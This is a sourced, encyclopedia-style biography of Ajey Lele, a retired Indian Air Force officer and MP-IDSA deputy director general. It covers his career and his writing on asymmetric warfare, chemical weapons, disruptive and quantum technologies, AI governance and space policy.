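# Ajey Lele: Indian Air Force officer and analyst of strategic technologies

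## What did Ajey Lele do before he became a full-time analyst?

Ajey Lele is a retired Indian Air Force officer who writes about military technology. He holds the rank of Group Captain, equal to a colonel in the army. He is Deputy Director General, the second most senior post, at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a New Delhi think tank that India's Ministry of Defence funds. His books cover biological weapons, weather, space, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. Many of these are strategic technologies, which can change the military balance between states.

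Lele trained as a physicist, served in the Air Force for probably more than two decades, and wrote a doctoral thesis on how states respond to guerrillas and terrorists. He finished his doctorate, published three books and took up a research fellowship while still serving. His biographies usually say only that he began as an officer and took early retirement to pursue academic interests, which is accurate but misleadingly suggests that his academic work began after he retired.

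### Service in the Air Force

The only source for when Lele's career as an officer began is the staff profile MP-IDSA carried in 2024, which gave the year as 1987. By 2026 the profile page, MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele*, no longer included the year, though the wording around it had barely changed. The institute had clearly revised the text in between, because the number of books Lele has edited rose from seven to eight. It may have removed the year because it was wrong, or just to shorten the text. 1987 is probably right, since his publishers' biographies don't give a different date and Lele was already a senior member of the institute when it published the year.

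Lele served in the Air Force's meteorological branch, which forecasts the weather, according to the author note in his *Strategic Meteorology* (2022). MP-IDSA does not name his branch. The same note appears on the Indian bookseller Bookswagon's page *Ajey Lele* and in a German shop's listing for Lele's book. All three have "carrier" in place of "career", so they are copies of one text, most likely the publisher's, and count as one piece of evidence. It is still decent evidence, because authors normally supply or approve their own notes, and the branch fits a physicist who has written two books on weather and war.

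A military meteorologist forecasts for particular operations. Before an air strike, for example, the forecaster estimates the height of the cloud base over the target. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or a soldier shines on the target. Thick cloud blocks the beam, so low cloud may force the planners to choose another weapon or another day. Warm, thin air at a mountain airfield reduces lift and engine thrust, so the forecast also helps determine how much fuel and ordnance an aircraft can take off with. The same weather can affect the two sides differently if their equipment differs. Lieutenant Colonel Lauren McQuone, writing as commander of a US Air Force weather squadron, argues that good analysis shows where weather leaves the enemy more exposed than one's own side, and that decision-makers don't yet grasp how useful this is.

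In India the branch has its own senior officer, the Assistant Chief of Air Staff (Meteorology). According to the India Meteorological Department's *Advances in Aviation Met and Services*, Air Vice Marshal Ajit Tyagi held that post from 2005 to 2007 and then ran the country's civilian weather service from 2008 to 2012. Some of the Air Force's forecasters also write about strategy. Squadron Leader Mona Arora, a serving officer, described the atmosphere as a domain where human action can affect military operations in *From Cloud Seeding to Weather Warfare* (2026). Lele had written about weather as a strategic question two decades earlier, in *Weather and Warfare* (2006).

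His rank is on record from about 2007. The editors' note in *Space Security and Global Cooperation*, a volume of conference papers he edited with the researcher Gunjan Singh, describes Wing Commander Lele as "an Air Force officer currently working with IDSA", the institute's name at the time. Wing Commander is one step below Group Captain. The note is undated, but the book's description refers to China's anti-satellite test of January 2007, and the note credits Lele with only two earlier books. His third, *Strategic Technologies for the Military*, came out in November 2009. Its author note, reproduced on the bookseller Bookswagon's page, also calls him a Wing Commander. He still held that rank in November 2011, when IDSA (2011) listed him among the winners of an in-house award for journal articles. None of these notices names a squadron or a station, or dates a promotion. For the years between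 1987 and his first book in 2004, the only recorded detail of his service is the name of his branch.

Lele retired as a Group Captain, according to the author note in his *Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security* (2019). Indian officers normally retire at an age that depends on their rank and branch. Those who want to leave sooner can apply for what is called premature retirement, and they keep their rank as a title afterwards. The term implies nothing about conduct or health. Lele left early for academic work, according to every biography that gives a reason, including the note in his *Quantum Technologies and Military Strategy* (2021).

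Lele's biographies do not say when he left the Air Force. He retired as a Group Captain, but the institute still called him a Wing Commander in November 2011. Unless that rank was out of date, his promotion and retirement should both fall between then and the publication of the 2019 book. If he did join in 1987, he served for at least 24 years, the last few of them at a think tank.

### Degrees

According to MP-IDSA, Lele has a master's degree in physics from Pune University, and a master's and an MPhil (a research degree between a master's and a doctorate) in defence and strategic studies from Madras University. His doctorate is from the School of International Studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU) in New Delhi. The 2009 author note mentions both master's degrees, so he had them by then, but the biographies do not give more precise dates. He probably studied physics first, because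 forecasting requires scientific training.

The doctorate is easier to trace, though two official records give different dates and supervisors. Shodhganga, an online repository of Indian theses, holds Lele's *State responses to asymmetric warfare*, a 161-page comparison of India, Israel and Sri Lanka. It gives 2005 as the year of completion and Amitabh Mattoo as the supervisor. The university's own list, JNU's *PhD Degrees Awarded*, has the same title under the name "Ajay Lele", with 2007 as the year of award and Swaran Singh as the supervisor.

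The spelling of the name need not cause doubt, because Lele (2014), in *Asymmetric Warfare*, cites the repository's record as his own earlier work. The dates can both be right, since examiners have to read a thesis and question the candidate between completion and award. The supervisors are harder to reconcile. Mattoo supervised at the same centre of the university, and the list names him as joint supervisor, with a colleague, of another thesis, awarded in 2008. A change of supervisor would explain both entries for Lele, but neither entry records one.

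### The thesis on asymmetric warfare

Lele's 2014 article, adapted from part of the thesis for a Colombian journal, sets out the thesis's central idea. Asymmetric warfare, in the broad sense, is fighting in which one side avoids the other's strengths and attacks its weaknesses by unexpected means. Lele finds the term difficult because it covers nearly everything, since any clever combatant looks for such an advantage. He first sorts the cases using another writer's scheme. Two similar forces may differ in numbers or quality of command. One side may have technology, training or tactics good enough to outweigh the enemy's numbers. Or a state may fight by proxy, usually in secret, through an armed group that shares its interests.

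He then narrows the term to mean a non-state actor using unconventional tools and tactics against a state's vulnerabilities, to achieve a disproportionate effect and undermine the state's will to reach its strategic objectives. Because the target is the state's will, he calls asymmetric war a contest of will and holds that psychological defeat often does more lasting damage than a lost battle. He considers terrorism one tactic open to the weaker side, and objects to writers who treat "terrorism" and "asymmetric war" as interchangeable.

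The definition suits a study of India, Israel and Sri Lanka, all of which have fought long campaigns against armed groups, but it fits poorly with the historical examples in the same article. Lele's first example is Hannibal, who in 218 BC marched about 40,000 men, 9,000 cavalry and some elephants over the Alps in 14 days, lost nearly half the men on the way, and still beat the Romans three times in three years. His second is Vietnam, where the United States had 543,000 troops by early 1969 and lost to an opponent with less firepower and manpower. Carthage and North Vietnam were states, however, and in his third example, the Gulf War of 1991, states fought on both sides. The stronger side, the American-led coalition, won that war through asymmetry, with stealth aircraft and precision weapons, while Iraq launched Scud missiles. The examples illustrate the broad sense of the term, which Lele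 has found too loose to be useful.

Lele argues that a weak power's chance of winning depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. The stronger side tends to win when both fight in the same way, because numbers and equipment then decide the outcome, but the weaker side has the better chance when they fight in opposite ways. For example, guerrillas who refuse a pitched battle leave a large army with little to destroy while its costs keep rising. Lele applies this regardless of either side's type of government or weapons, which is striking because he later made weapons technology his main subject.

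The article also contains a hint of that later interest. Lele argues that war is dividing into two kinds, one in which states compete through advanced technology and another in which mostly non-state groups rely on unconventional methods. His doctorate dealt with the non-state groups, but most of his books are about the technology.

### The institute he joined

The institute began in 1965 as a registered society in New Delhi. A reference entry, *Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA)* (2016), describes it as a non-partisan, autonomous body that the defence ministry funds and that plays a key role in shaping India's foreign and security policies.

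The government has a role in running the institute, although it is described as autonomous. According to a public disclosure by IDSA, the Executive Council that governs it includes the Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary, the top civil servants in their ministries, who sit ex officio. The Director General, the Deputy Director General and a staff representative also sit ex officio, and the annual general meeting elects the other members for two-year terms. Politicians have served as the institute's president, including A.K. Antony, who held the post in 2011 while he was defence minister. IDSA's rankings in a University of Pennsylvania survey, listed in its annual report for 2012–13, included sixteenth place among the best "Government Affiliated Think Tanks".

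The institute is legally independent but relies on the ministry for its money, and ministers and officials hold positions near the top. This matters to Lele's readers because he often writes about technologies that the ministry might buy or develop. His biographies don't suggest that the ministry directs what he writes, but such short biographies probably wouldn't mention it if it did.

In February 2020, the central government renamed the institute after the late Manohar Parrikar, who was defence minister from November 2014 to March 2017. The ministry described the change as a tribute to Parrikar's commitment and legacy, according to the magazine Organiser's *IDSA renamed as Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses* (2020). Lele's earlier books and articles therefore give his affiliation as IDSA, and his later ones as MP-IDSA.

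The institute's researchers come from universities and the armed forces. At its foundation day in November 2011, the Director General, N.S. Sisodia, called for measures to "encourage and incentivize officers from defence forces to join IDSA" for two to three years at a time. According to IDSA's report of the speech, he expected this to give civilian scholars soldiers to talk to and future commanders a broader education. Lele and an army brigadier, Harinder Singh, were among the scholars the institute honoured that day.

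Lele's connection with the institute lasted longer than the two or three years Sisodia had in mind. He was a Research Fellow there by November 2009 and held the same title in 2014. His biographies do not say whether the Air Force posted him to the institute or he arranged the move himself.

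## What posts has he held at the institute, and what did he do in them?

Lele has held four titles at the institute and has been its Deputy Director General since about March 2024. Before that he headed its research centre on strategic technologies, edited a magazine on chemical and biological weapons, and won two of the institute's awards. His profile doesn't date his posts, but the institute's notices of his new articles give his title at the time, which shows roughly when one title replaced another.

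| Title | Earliest record | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Research Fellow | September–December 2007 | 2014 |
| Senior Fellow | about March 2017 | 7 May 2021 |
| Consultant | 26 June 2023 | 28 February 2024 |
| Deputy Director General | 12 March 2024 | late November 2026 |

Lele was writing for the institute's website before the first of these records. MP-IDSA's archive has his comment on the maiden flight of the Airbus A380 in April 2005. Others from the next year or so discuss American plans to put weapons in space and Hamas's election victory in Gaza and the West Bank. In one, he complained that Indian intellectuals were arguing over the nuclear deal with President Bush and ignoring bird flu, which had already reached the country. It is unclear whether he was on the staff then or contributing from outside.

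An older MP-IDSA author page, whose newest commentary dates from March 2017, lists him as a retired Group Captain and a Senior Fellow. If the page is that old, he retired from the Air Force between November 2011 and early 2017. He was still a Senior Fellow when MP-IDSA announced his book on quantum technology in May 2021.

By June 2023 MP-IDSA was calling him a Consultant. Indian institutions often give that title to people who stay on under contract after retirement age, and he may have been one of them. Between 26 June and 31 July 2023 he published nine articles, eight of them about the Moon or the Artemis Accords, the American-led agreement on space exploration that India had just joined.

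Lele probably became Deputy Director General in early March 2024 or slightly before, since MP-IDSA used his old title on 28 February and the new one on 12 March. An earlier holder of the post, Major General Bipin Bakshi, worked at the institute from 2020 to 2023, according to MP-IDSA's *Bipin Bakshi*. The post was therefore empty or held by someone else for at least two months before Lele took over. Brigadier Rumel Dahiya held it in 2013, so at least two of Lele's predecessors came from the army.

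He wrote only slightly less after taking the new post. MP-IDSA announced nine articles by him between 22 November 2024 and 24 January 2025. His MP-IDSA profile still listed the title in late November 2026.

### The Centre on Strategic Technologies

The centre studies technologies that could affect India's national security, mainly space and what the institute calls critical technologies. It also covers cyber security and chemical and biological weapons, particularly the spread of these weapons to new states and their use by terrorists. The institute now combines this work with research on the United States and Canada. IDSA's *North America & Strategic Technologies* lists seven members for the combined centre, and Lele is no longer among them. Four are research analysts, the most junior grade on the list.

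In 2024 MP-IDSA wrote that Lele had "headed" the centre, but by 2026 it had changed this to "a part of" the centre. He almost certainly did head it in 2019, because the author note for his book on disruptive technologies, published that year, lists him as its current head. Lele may have written the note himself, but the institute reproduces it on its own website and repeated the claim in 2024. The newer wording is also compatible with his having been head. The dates he started and stopped are unknown, as is the reason for the change.

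The institute's site has no description of the job, but the centre's publications suggest how its members divided the work. Another version of the centre's page from IDSA lists nine books and monographs. At least three are Lele's, on quantum technology, disruptive technologies and the Outer Space Treaty. Most of the rest are on drones, 5G networks and cyberspace, which other people covered. Because he had so few colleagues, heading the centre probably involved more research than management.

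In 2009 the institute published a report on space security by a working group it had formed with the Indian Pugwash Society, the Indian branch of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. The group's experts covered the technology, law, politics and diplomacy of the subject. IDSA's summary does not list them, so Lele's part in it is uncertain, although he was already editing conference papers on space security with Gunjan Singh.

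A 2014 study of strategic materials, which MP-IDSA lists among Lele's publications, is a better guide to his own project work. Strategic materials are minerals that industry needs but a country has trouble obtaining, because deposits are scarce or other states restrict the supply. The study covers India's position, including in rare earths, and how it might change, and it ends with recommendations, which makes it closer to a policy paper than to academic research.

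### CBW Magazine

Lele's longest-documented editorial job was on a periodical about chemical and biological weapons, IDSA's *CBW Magazine*. The first issue covered September to December 2007, and its editorial introduced the magazine as the first of its kind in India. Lele was Executive Editor, and the institute's director, N.S. Sisodia, was Editor. A profile of Lele by the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, a research group, calls him the founding editor, which is reasonable if Sisodia's title was mostly formal, as a director's often is.

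According to the editorial, the staff had debated whether to produce a magazine or a scholarly journal, and settled on a mixture. Each issue was to have a cover story, a profile of one country, a book review and a digest of news. The invited articles were more like those in a journal, but they cited only selected sources, which made the magazine easier to read but harder to check.

In the first issue's invited article, B.S. Malik, a retired lieutenant general, asked how a state can deter terrorists from using disease as a weapon. It can threaten punishment, or it can build defences good enough that an attack would fail. Malik saw little value in punishment and dismissed a nuclear strike as a response to terrorism. He preferred defence, and argued that India was well placed to provide it because its drug companies could develop treatments that the security services would get as a by-product.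 He also questioned American priorities. In 2006 the United States spent $120 million on influenza, which killed about 36,000 Americans a year, and $1.76 billion on anthrax, which had killed five people in the 2001 attacks.

Lele wrote the cover story on the first ten years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons, and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By Lele's count, 182 states with 98 per cent of the world's population had joined, and the inspectors had made more than 2,500 visits.

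He was less impressed by the pace of destruction. Six members, including India, had declared a total of about 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, of which Russia held 40,000 and the United States 27,000. They had destroyed little more than a quarter by the original deadline of April 2007. The members had extended the deadline to April 2012, which Lele considered totally unrealistic for Russia and the United States. He cited an estimate that the United States would need until 2023, and it finished in July of that year.

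The article also describes a weakness in the inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but in ten years none had done so. Lele reports the usual explanation, that the accused state might demand one in return. If every government reasons this way, a member that cheats has little to fear from these inspections.

Lele also dates the treaty's first review conference to 2001, though it met in 2003. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason to check the magazine's details before relying on them.

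Later issues kept the same mixture. The second, introduced in CBW Magazine's *Editorial* (2008), focused on how to organise defensive measures during and after an attack. Another issue, CBW Magazine (2008), had articles on India's policy and the American anthrax investigation, and began a regular feature on organisations in the field. Lele was still Executive Editor when an issue of CBW Magazine discussed the January 2010 execution of Saddam Hussein's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, "Chemical Ali". By then Gunjan Singh, who had joined as an editorial assistant, was one of two assistant editors.

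The editors had hoped to publish the magazine quarterly, but it later became half-yearly. It probably lasted until at least the end of 2014, because the centre's list includes *Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*, a piece by the head of the OPCW, Üzümcü (2014), dated July to December. There is no record of how long Lele stayed on as editor, but he kept working on the subject. In late 2024 he and three co-authors published a report with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate like the OPCW.

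### Two awards from the institute

Both of Lele's known honours came from the institute where he worked. In 2011 he was one of six current and former scholars to receive the IDSA President's Award, which refers to the institute's president, not the President of India. Each won for a research article in a peer-reviewed journal of international standing. The announcement lists the winners but not their articles, so it is unclear which of Lele's won. He has written for *Space Policy* and *Astropolitics*, either of which might qualify.

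The K. Subrahmanyam Award of 2013 is the more significant of the two. It commemorates a former director of the institute, one of India's best-known strategic thinkers. According to IDSA's *K.Subrahmanyam Award*, it goes to an Indian scholar, journalist or analyst for an outstanding contribution to strategic and security studies, with preference for people under 50. The institute advertises for nominations and appoints a jury of eminent people to choose the winner. The prize is 100,000 rupees and a citation.

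Lele's profile says he won the award for "outstanding contribution in the area of strategic and security studies", which repeats the award's general terms and doesn't identify a particular work. Other winners' citations can be more specific. For example, the jury chose the journalist Shishir Gupta for a book on the border dispute with China, according to IDSA's *K. Subrahmanyam Award for Excellence in Research on Strategic and Security Issues*.

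Lele probably received his award at the institute's foundation day on 9 November 2013. The programme in IDSA's *Events* set aside five minutes for both awards but didn't name the winners. However, awards aren't always presented in the year attached to them. Gupta received the 2015 award in March 2017.

Lele was a fellow at the institute, which also chose the jury, so this prize is weaker evidence of his standing than an outside prize would be. But it was not reserved for staff, and the winners in the three preceding years all worked elsewhere: Srikanth Kondapalli, a China specialist at JNU, according to IDSA (2010); the historian Srinath Raghavan in 2011; and Kanti Bajpai, then at the National University of Singapore, according to IDSA (2012). The President's Award also involved some outside judgment, since a journal's referees had to accept the article first.

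### Writing outside the institute

Lele has been associated with the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict since it began, according to its profile of him, which lists no formal post there. He writes for it regularly, and its website has published his articles on chemical terrorism, the Artemis Accords and Israel's killing of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. He also writes for newspapers, news sites and the online magazine *The Space Review*.

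The institute announces these articles on its website, and since mid-2024 it has usually added a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and in no way reflect those of MP-IDSA or the Government of India. Among its notices of Lele's work, the disclaimer first appears on 29 June 2024, less than four months after he first appeared as Deputy Director General. Two notices in early July lack it, but it became routine from the middle of that month. Notices from his time as a Consultant do not include it.

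The institute has not explained the change, but his promotion would have been a good reason for it. In September 2024, for example, Lele argued that India should work with smaller Southeast Asian countries in space to "checkmate" China. Because he was a senior official of a ministry-funded institute, foreign readers could take this as a hint of government policy. The disclaimer guards against that, but it leaves unclear whether anyone at the institute reads his articles before they appear.

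## What do his books and articles say about new military technologies?

Lele's central claim is that military technology cannot win a war alone, but gives armed forces an advantage and can deter an enemy from attacking. He makes this case most fully in a 2019 book on disruptive technologies. His later writing deals more with competition between countries and with rules for new technologies. A 2021 book describes a race in quantum technology between the United States and China, and by February 2026 he wanted India to press for an eventual binding agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

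### Disease, weather and materials

Lele's first book was *Bio-Weapons: The Genie in the Bottle*, which the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict dates to 2004, three years after the American anthrax letters. He began editing *CBW Magazine* in 2007.

In *Weather and Warfare* (2006), Lele argues that commanders need to consider weather, climate and terrain at every level, from a single battle to national strategy, because modern states are limited in how they can fight. They have to keep civilian damage low and observe truces, and they may own weapons that they cannot acceptably use. He also argues that existing military methods of assessing the weather are inadequate for future threats.

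In October 2009 Lele turned from weather forecasting to weather modification in a comment for MP-IDSA on China's weather experiments. He warned that a state working over its own territory can affect the weather in neighbouring countries, and called on China to clear up the suspicions it had aroused. Such suspicions are hard to settle because nobody can observe how much rain would have fallen without the experiment. He returned to the subject in *Strategic Meteorology* (2022), long after leaving the Air Force's weather branch.

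*Strategic Technologies for the Military* was published in 2009. Bookswagon also lists *Asia 2030* (July 2011), *Strategic Materials* (May 2014) and a volume on Covid-19 (August 2024) under Lele's name, but does not distinguish the books he wrote from those he edited. MP-IDSA credits him with writing ten books and editing eight.

### Disruptive technologies

*Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security* (2019) is the broadest of these books. In the first of its 14 chapters, Lele discusses theories of technology and technology's place in national power, along with natural, political, cultural and psychological factors. The next chapter introduces disruptive technologies in defence, and the last deals with arms control.

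The 11 chapters in between cover one subject each: hypersonic weapons, new materials, additive manufacturing (3D printing), inexhaustible power sources, genomics, AI, big data, cloud computing, the internet of things, blockchain and "Industry 4.0" (the automation of factories with networked machines). Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, are the only weapons on the list. Most of the others are civilian technologies with military uses. A warship with a 3D printer, for example, could make a spare part at sea. The book has 234 pages, or about 17 per chapter, so it surveys these technologies without studying any of them in detail.

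Lele is more interested in how armed forces should handle new inventions than in predicting them. He says they should work out what a technology is good for, how it fits with their existing equipment, and how much it would add. They may then have to change their doctrine, the principles by which they fight, or the purchase will bring little benefit. For example, an army that buys fast drones wastes much of their speed if every strike request still has to go through several headquarters.

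The American defeat in Vietnam, one of Lele's examples of asymmetric warfare, supports the claim that technology alone does not win wars. The claim about deterrence is sound for some of the technologies in the book but weaker for others. A capability can deter a state only if that state knows about it and believes in it. Foreign governments can watch a hypersonic missile test, but they can't easily judge the quality of another army's software, which that army has good reason to keep secret. Superior equipment also doesn't reliably deter the guerrillas and terrorists Lele studied for his doctorate, because they expect to fight a stronger enemy.

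In the arms control chapter, Lele warns that better computer simulation could reduce the need to test weapons physically, so armed forces might adopt them before anyone has understood and corrected their faults. He expects this to strain regional and global systems of governance. Fewer tests would also give other states less to observe, and arms control often depends on seeing what a rival is doing. He considers the arms control problems raised by several technologies, including 3D printing, which could help a state get round controls on missile parts. Blockchain might help arms control by keeping reliable records of nuclear exports.

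### Autonomous weapons

In the article *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lele (2019) gives two reasons for armed forces to develop AI: to improve their existing equipment and to create new kinds of weapon. He expects these new weapons to have a lasting effect on how armies fight, even if they don't replace any particular older weapon. This sense of "disruptive" is broader than the usual business one, in which a new product displaces an old one.

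Lele adopts a definition of autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. He doubts that anyone can define a *lethal* autonomous weapon precisely, because it is hard to say which actions count as lethal. For example, a cyberattack that opened a dam's gates could drown many people, though cyberwarfare is often called bloodless.

Lele distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people fly a Predator drone by remote control. At the next, the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, follows its programmed flight by itself, usually with people monitoring it. At the highest, the Aegis system on warships can identify and engage incoming threats on its own. He saw armed forces moving away from weapons that need a person's approval for each attack, towards weapons that a person can only interrupt. People still disagreed about whether to remove humans from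 the decision altogether.

Part of the appeal of uncrewed aircraft is practical. They need no life support, so they can be smaller and stealthier and fly further. They can also enter areas contaminated by nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Lele says that autonomous systems could cost a third as much as crewed ones to buy and two-thirds as much to operate.

Lele thought a serious weakness of the autonomous weapons of 2019 was that, once launched, they had little chance of changing target or calling off the attack, because they could not assess the situation well enough to determine whether they should kill. He writes that to a machine, a battle tank and an old lady in a wheelchair are both sets of "bits and bytes".

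He is less convincing when he describes fully autonomous weapons as mainly defensive. He argues that a machine cannot decide to start a war unless someone has programmed it to, and that nearly all existing systems respond to incoming missiles. But a weapon can be offensive without starting the war. For example, a drone that crosses a border and picks its own targets is attacking, even if a general ordered the invasion.

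Lele accepts that some future weapons could be offensive, but he supports this by wrongly saying that two American ground robots, PackBot and SWORDS, could decide for themselves to open fire. US troops used PackBots unarmed, for scouting and bomb disposal, and a soldier had to fire the gun on SWORDS by remote control.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Lele reported broad agreement that people should keep control of these weapons, but no agreement on what "meaningful human control" requires. Opponents fear that machines will not distinguish civilians from fighters as the laws of war require, and that nobody will be accountable for their failures. Six years later, *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025), a paper from the Indian policy research centre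 Takshashila Institution, reported that governments still disagreed about what human control meant and whether to make the rules legally binding.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lele (2019) noted that civilian and military research on AI had begun at almost the same time, whereas the internet and satellite navigation have military origins. One practical consequence, which became important in his later writing, is that if private companies have the best AI, a defence ministry has to buy it from them, and they may set conditions.

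By March 2023 he had gone further, writing that AI might emerge as a "new nuclear power" and remake the global order, according to MP-IDSA's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The comparison may be reasonable for AI's effect on the balance of power, but it is a poor guide to controlling AI. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium, but military AI is harder to identify because the same model can summarise reports for a hospital or an air force.

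### The quantum race

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single particles, such as atoms and photons, to compute, communicate and measure. Lele's *Quantum Technologies and Military Strategy* (2021) has ten chapters in 182 pages. After ten pages on the physics, he covers quantum computers, cryptography, communications and a possible quantum internet. The longest chapter, at 40 pages, covers global investments. The chapter on military relevance is 27 pages long, and the one on the "Quantum (Arms) Race" is 28.

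Lele argues that the defence uses of these technologies are becoming obvious and will probably change the nature of warfare. He discusses what quantum weapons might look like and describes a global "(arms) race" in which the United States and China are the most important competitors. The brackets leave open whether they are racing for weapons or for the technology in general.

*Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina 2025), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports Lele's argument about the rivalry more than his argument about the weapons.

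China and the United States are the two main rivals in quantum technology. By mid-2025 China had announced $15.3 billion of government investment in it, the United States $7.7 billion, the European Union with Norway and Switzerland $11.7 billion, and India $0.72 billion. These figures are weak evidence of who is ahead, because they cover only what governments have promised, not what they have spent or achieved. They also leave out private investment, an estimated $8.5 billion of which had gone to quantum start-ups by April 2024.

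Codebreaking is the best reason to call the competition a race. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much military and diplomatic communication. A state can intercept encrypted messages now and store them until it has such a machine, so the first to build one could read years of its rivals' secrets. New encryption methods can protect future messages, but not those a rival has already stored. As of July 2025, no quantum computer had conclusively outperformed ordinary computers on a useful problem, though some experts expected one to do so within one to three years.

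Krelina thinks quantum technologies are unlikely to produce new classes of weapons on their own, and expects them to improve existing systems instead. For example, an operator might replace a clock or a sensor with a more precise one. Navigation without satellites is among the nearer-term uses, and would be valuable wherever an enemy is jamming satellite signals.

Despite popular predictions, quantum sensors on satellites also seem unlikely to expose the submarines that carry nuclear missiles across the oceans. Satellites could not measure a submarine's faint magnetic or gravitational traces well enough. Even under ideal conditions, a quantum magnetometer could detect a submarine only within about 10 kilometres, though that is much farther than the several hundred metres of a conventional instrument. Quantum navigation could also help submarines hide by letting them stay deep for longer without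 surfacing to check their position. Quantum radar, which is popularly predicted to reveal stealth aircraft, is largely impractical with current technology.

Lele was therefore right to expect an important competition between the United States and China, but "arms race" suggests more weapons than quantum technology is likely to produce soon. The term also has political risks. Messmer, Shires and van Rij (2023), in *Quantum technology competition must not become an arms race*, accept that the competition is growing but warn that great-power rivalry could slow progress in fields such as medicine.

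Focusing on the two largest powers can also obscure India's rivalry with Pakistan. Krelina points out that India has more money and stronger research institutions than Pakistan. If these advantages gave India much better surveillance or more secure communications, the region could become less stable.

### Rules for AI

In early 2026 Lele wrote several articles about the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi that February. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, focused on the existential risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the emphasis had moved to AI's practical effects by the New Delhi summit, the first in the Global South.

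In January Lele and his colleague Meghna Pradhan wrote *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* for MP-IDSA, advising India on what to seek at the meeting. They were worried about unequal access to computing power, citing an estimate that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and Britain 5 per cent. They proposed that countries with spare capacity create a shared pool for researchers from the Global South. They also recommended that India promote cheaper AI that runs on ordinary processors, and standards that specify aims without prescribing methods.

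They opposed strict, binding rules, which they thought would restrict innovation in poorer countries while leaving the rich countries' lead intact. They also warned that governments could use "responsible AI" as cover for denying technology to developing countries, by setting vague safety thresholds and then calling a country's plans unsafe. This is a reasonable concern in India, which spent decades under export controls on nuclear and missile technology. They did accept that some uses, such as surveillance, need closer scrutiny, and that some commitments within voluntary frameworks could be obligatory "to a limited extent".

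Just before the AI summit, Lele still expected little from binding rules. He wrote on 15 February that progress on norms would probably be slow, voluntary and dependent on consensus, according to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele’s Article ‘4th Artificial Intelligence (AI) summit’* (2026).

On 23 February he assessed the summit's results in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an article in The Wire. He praised India for getting 86 countries to sign a declaration and for putting the Global South's concerns, such as limited computing power and unreliable internet access, before rich countries and technology companies. Companies also announced investments, including about $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries, but he cautioned that some might not materialise.

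He criticised the declaration for having no clear funding, timetable or monitoring, and for failing to address lethal autonomous weapons, biased algorithms, the misuse of surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He took its commitment to retraining workers as an indirect sign that fears of mass job losses might be overstated. That doesn't follow, since governments could promise retraining because they expect many people to lose their jobs.

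Lele wanted India to start pushing for binding rules eventually, though he accepted that demanding them immediately might drive away important countries and companies. He argued that competing companies and states would put their own advantage before safety, so only a binding system could reliably ensure transparency and punish misuse.

This is partly a difference of timing, because the January paper was about what India should accept at one summit. But the reasoning also changed. In January the main danger was that strong rules would hold back poorer countries, and in February it was that powerful companies would ignore weak rules. Lele did not explain how a binding agreement would avoid holding back poorer countries, though the January paper contains a possible answer, which is to make the obligations lighter for uses such as farming and health care.

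### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Lele's next article on AI, *Anthropic and AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (The Wire, 6 March 2026), discussed the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. The company had tried to set limits of its own. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, but US forces were reportedly still using Claude in the war against Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle plans.

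Lele saw a clear contradiction between the order and what the Pentagon was doing. But he himself says Trump had allowed six months to phase the technology out, so some continued use was to be expected. He argues more convincingly that military planning had come to depend so heavily on AI that even a presidential order could not remove it quickly.

Lele contrasted Anthropic, which he thought was willing to put ethics before immediate profit, with companies such as OpenAI that were ready to meet the military's demands, according to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele’s Article ‘Anthropic and AI’s Oppenheimer Moment’* (2026). A critic in Small Wars Journal (2026) is much less impressed. The company objected to autonomous targeting and domestic spying, but provided AI for a campaign that struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours. The critic calls this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".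 Anthropic did accept a cost to keep its two limits, which supports Lele's point about profit, but it did not refuse to take part in war.

The critic also objects that private contracts, rather than laws or treaties, now set many of the rules for AI in war. This strengthens Lele's February case for binding rules, because a company's limits apply only to its own products and a government can switch suppliers.

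## What do his books and articles say about space?

Lele has written or edited at least eight books about space. He judges a space programme mainly by what it adds to a country's security and influence. In 2012 he saw only a small race among Asian countries, but by 2023 he expected competition to grow. In March 2026 he asked whether India had put prestigious missions ahead of a satellite navigation system that its armed forces need.

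### American weapons and Chinese diplomacy

In 2005 the US Air Force asked President Bush for a directive that could have brought the United States closer to putting weapons in orbit. Lele (2005), in *The New US Agenda*, pointed out that such weapons would be legal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars only weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and in 2002 the United States had left a treaty that barred space-based missile interceptors. He thought the main obstacle was the cost, which was tentatively estimated at $220 billion to $1 trillion. He warned that if Congress agreed to pay, the biggest space arms race since the Cold War could follow.

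The article's author note lists him as a Wing Commander and a Research Fellow at IDSA, so he was on the institute's staff by mid-2005, about two years before the first issue of *CBW Magazine*.

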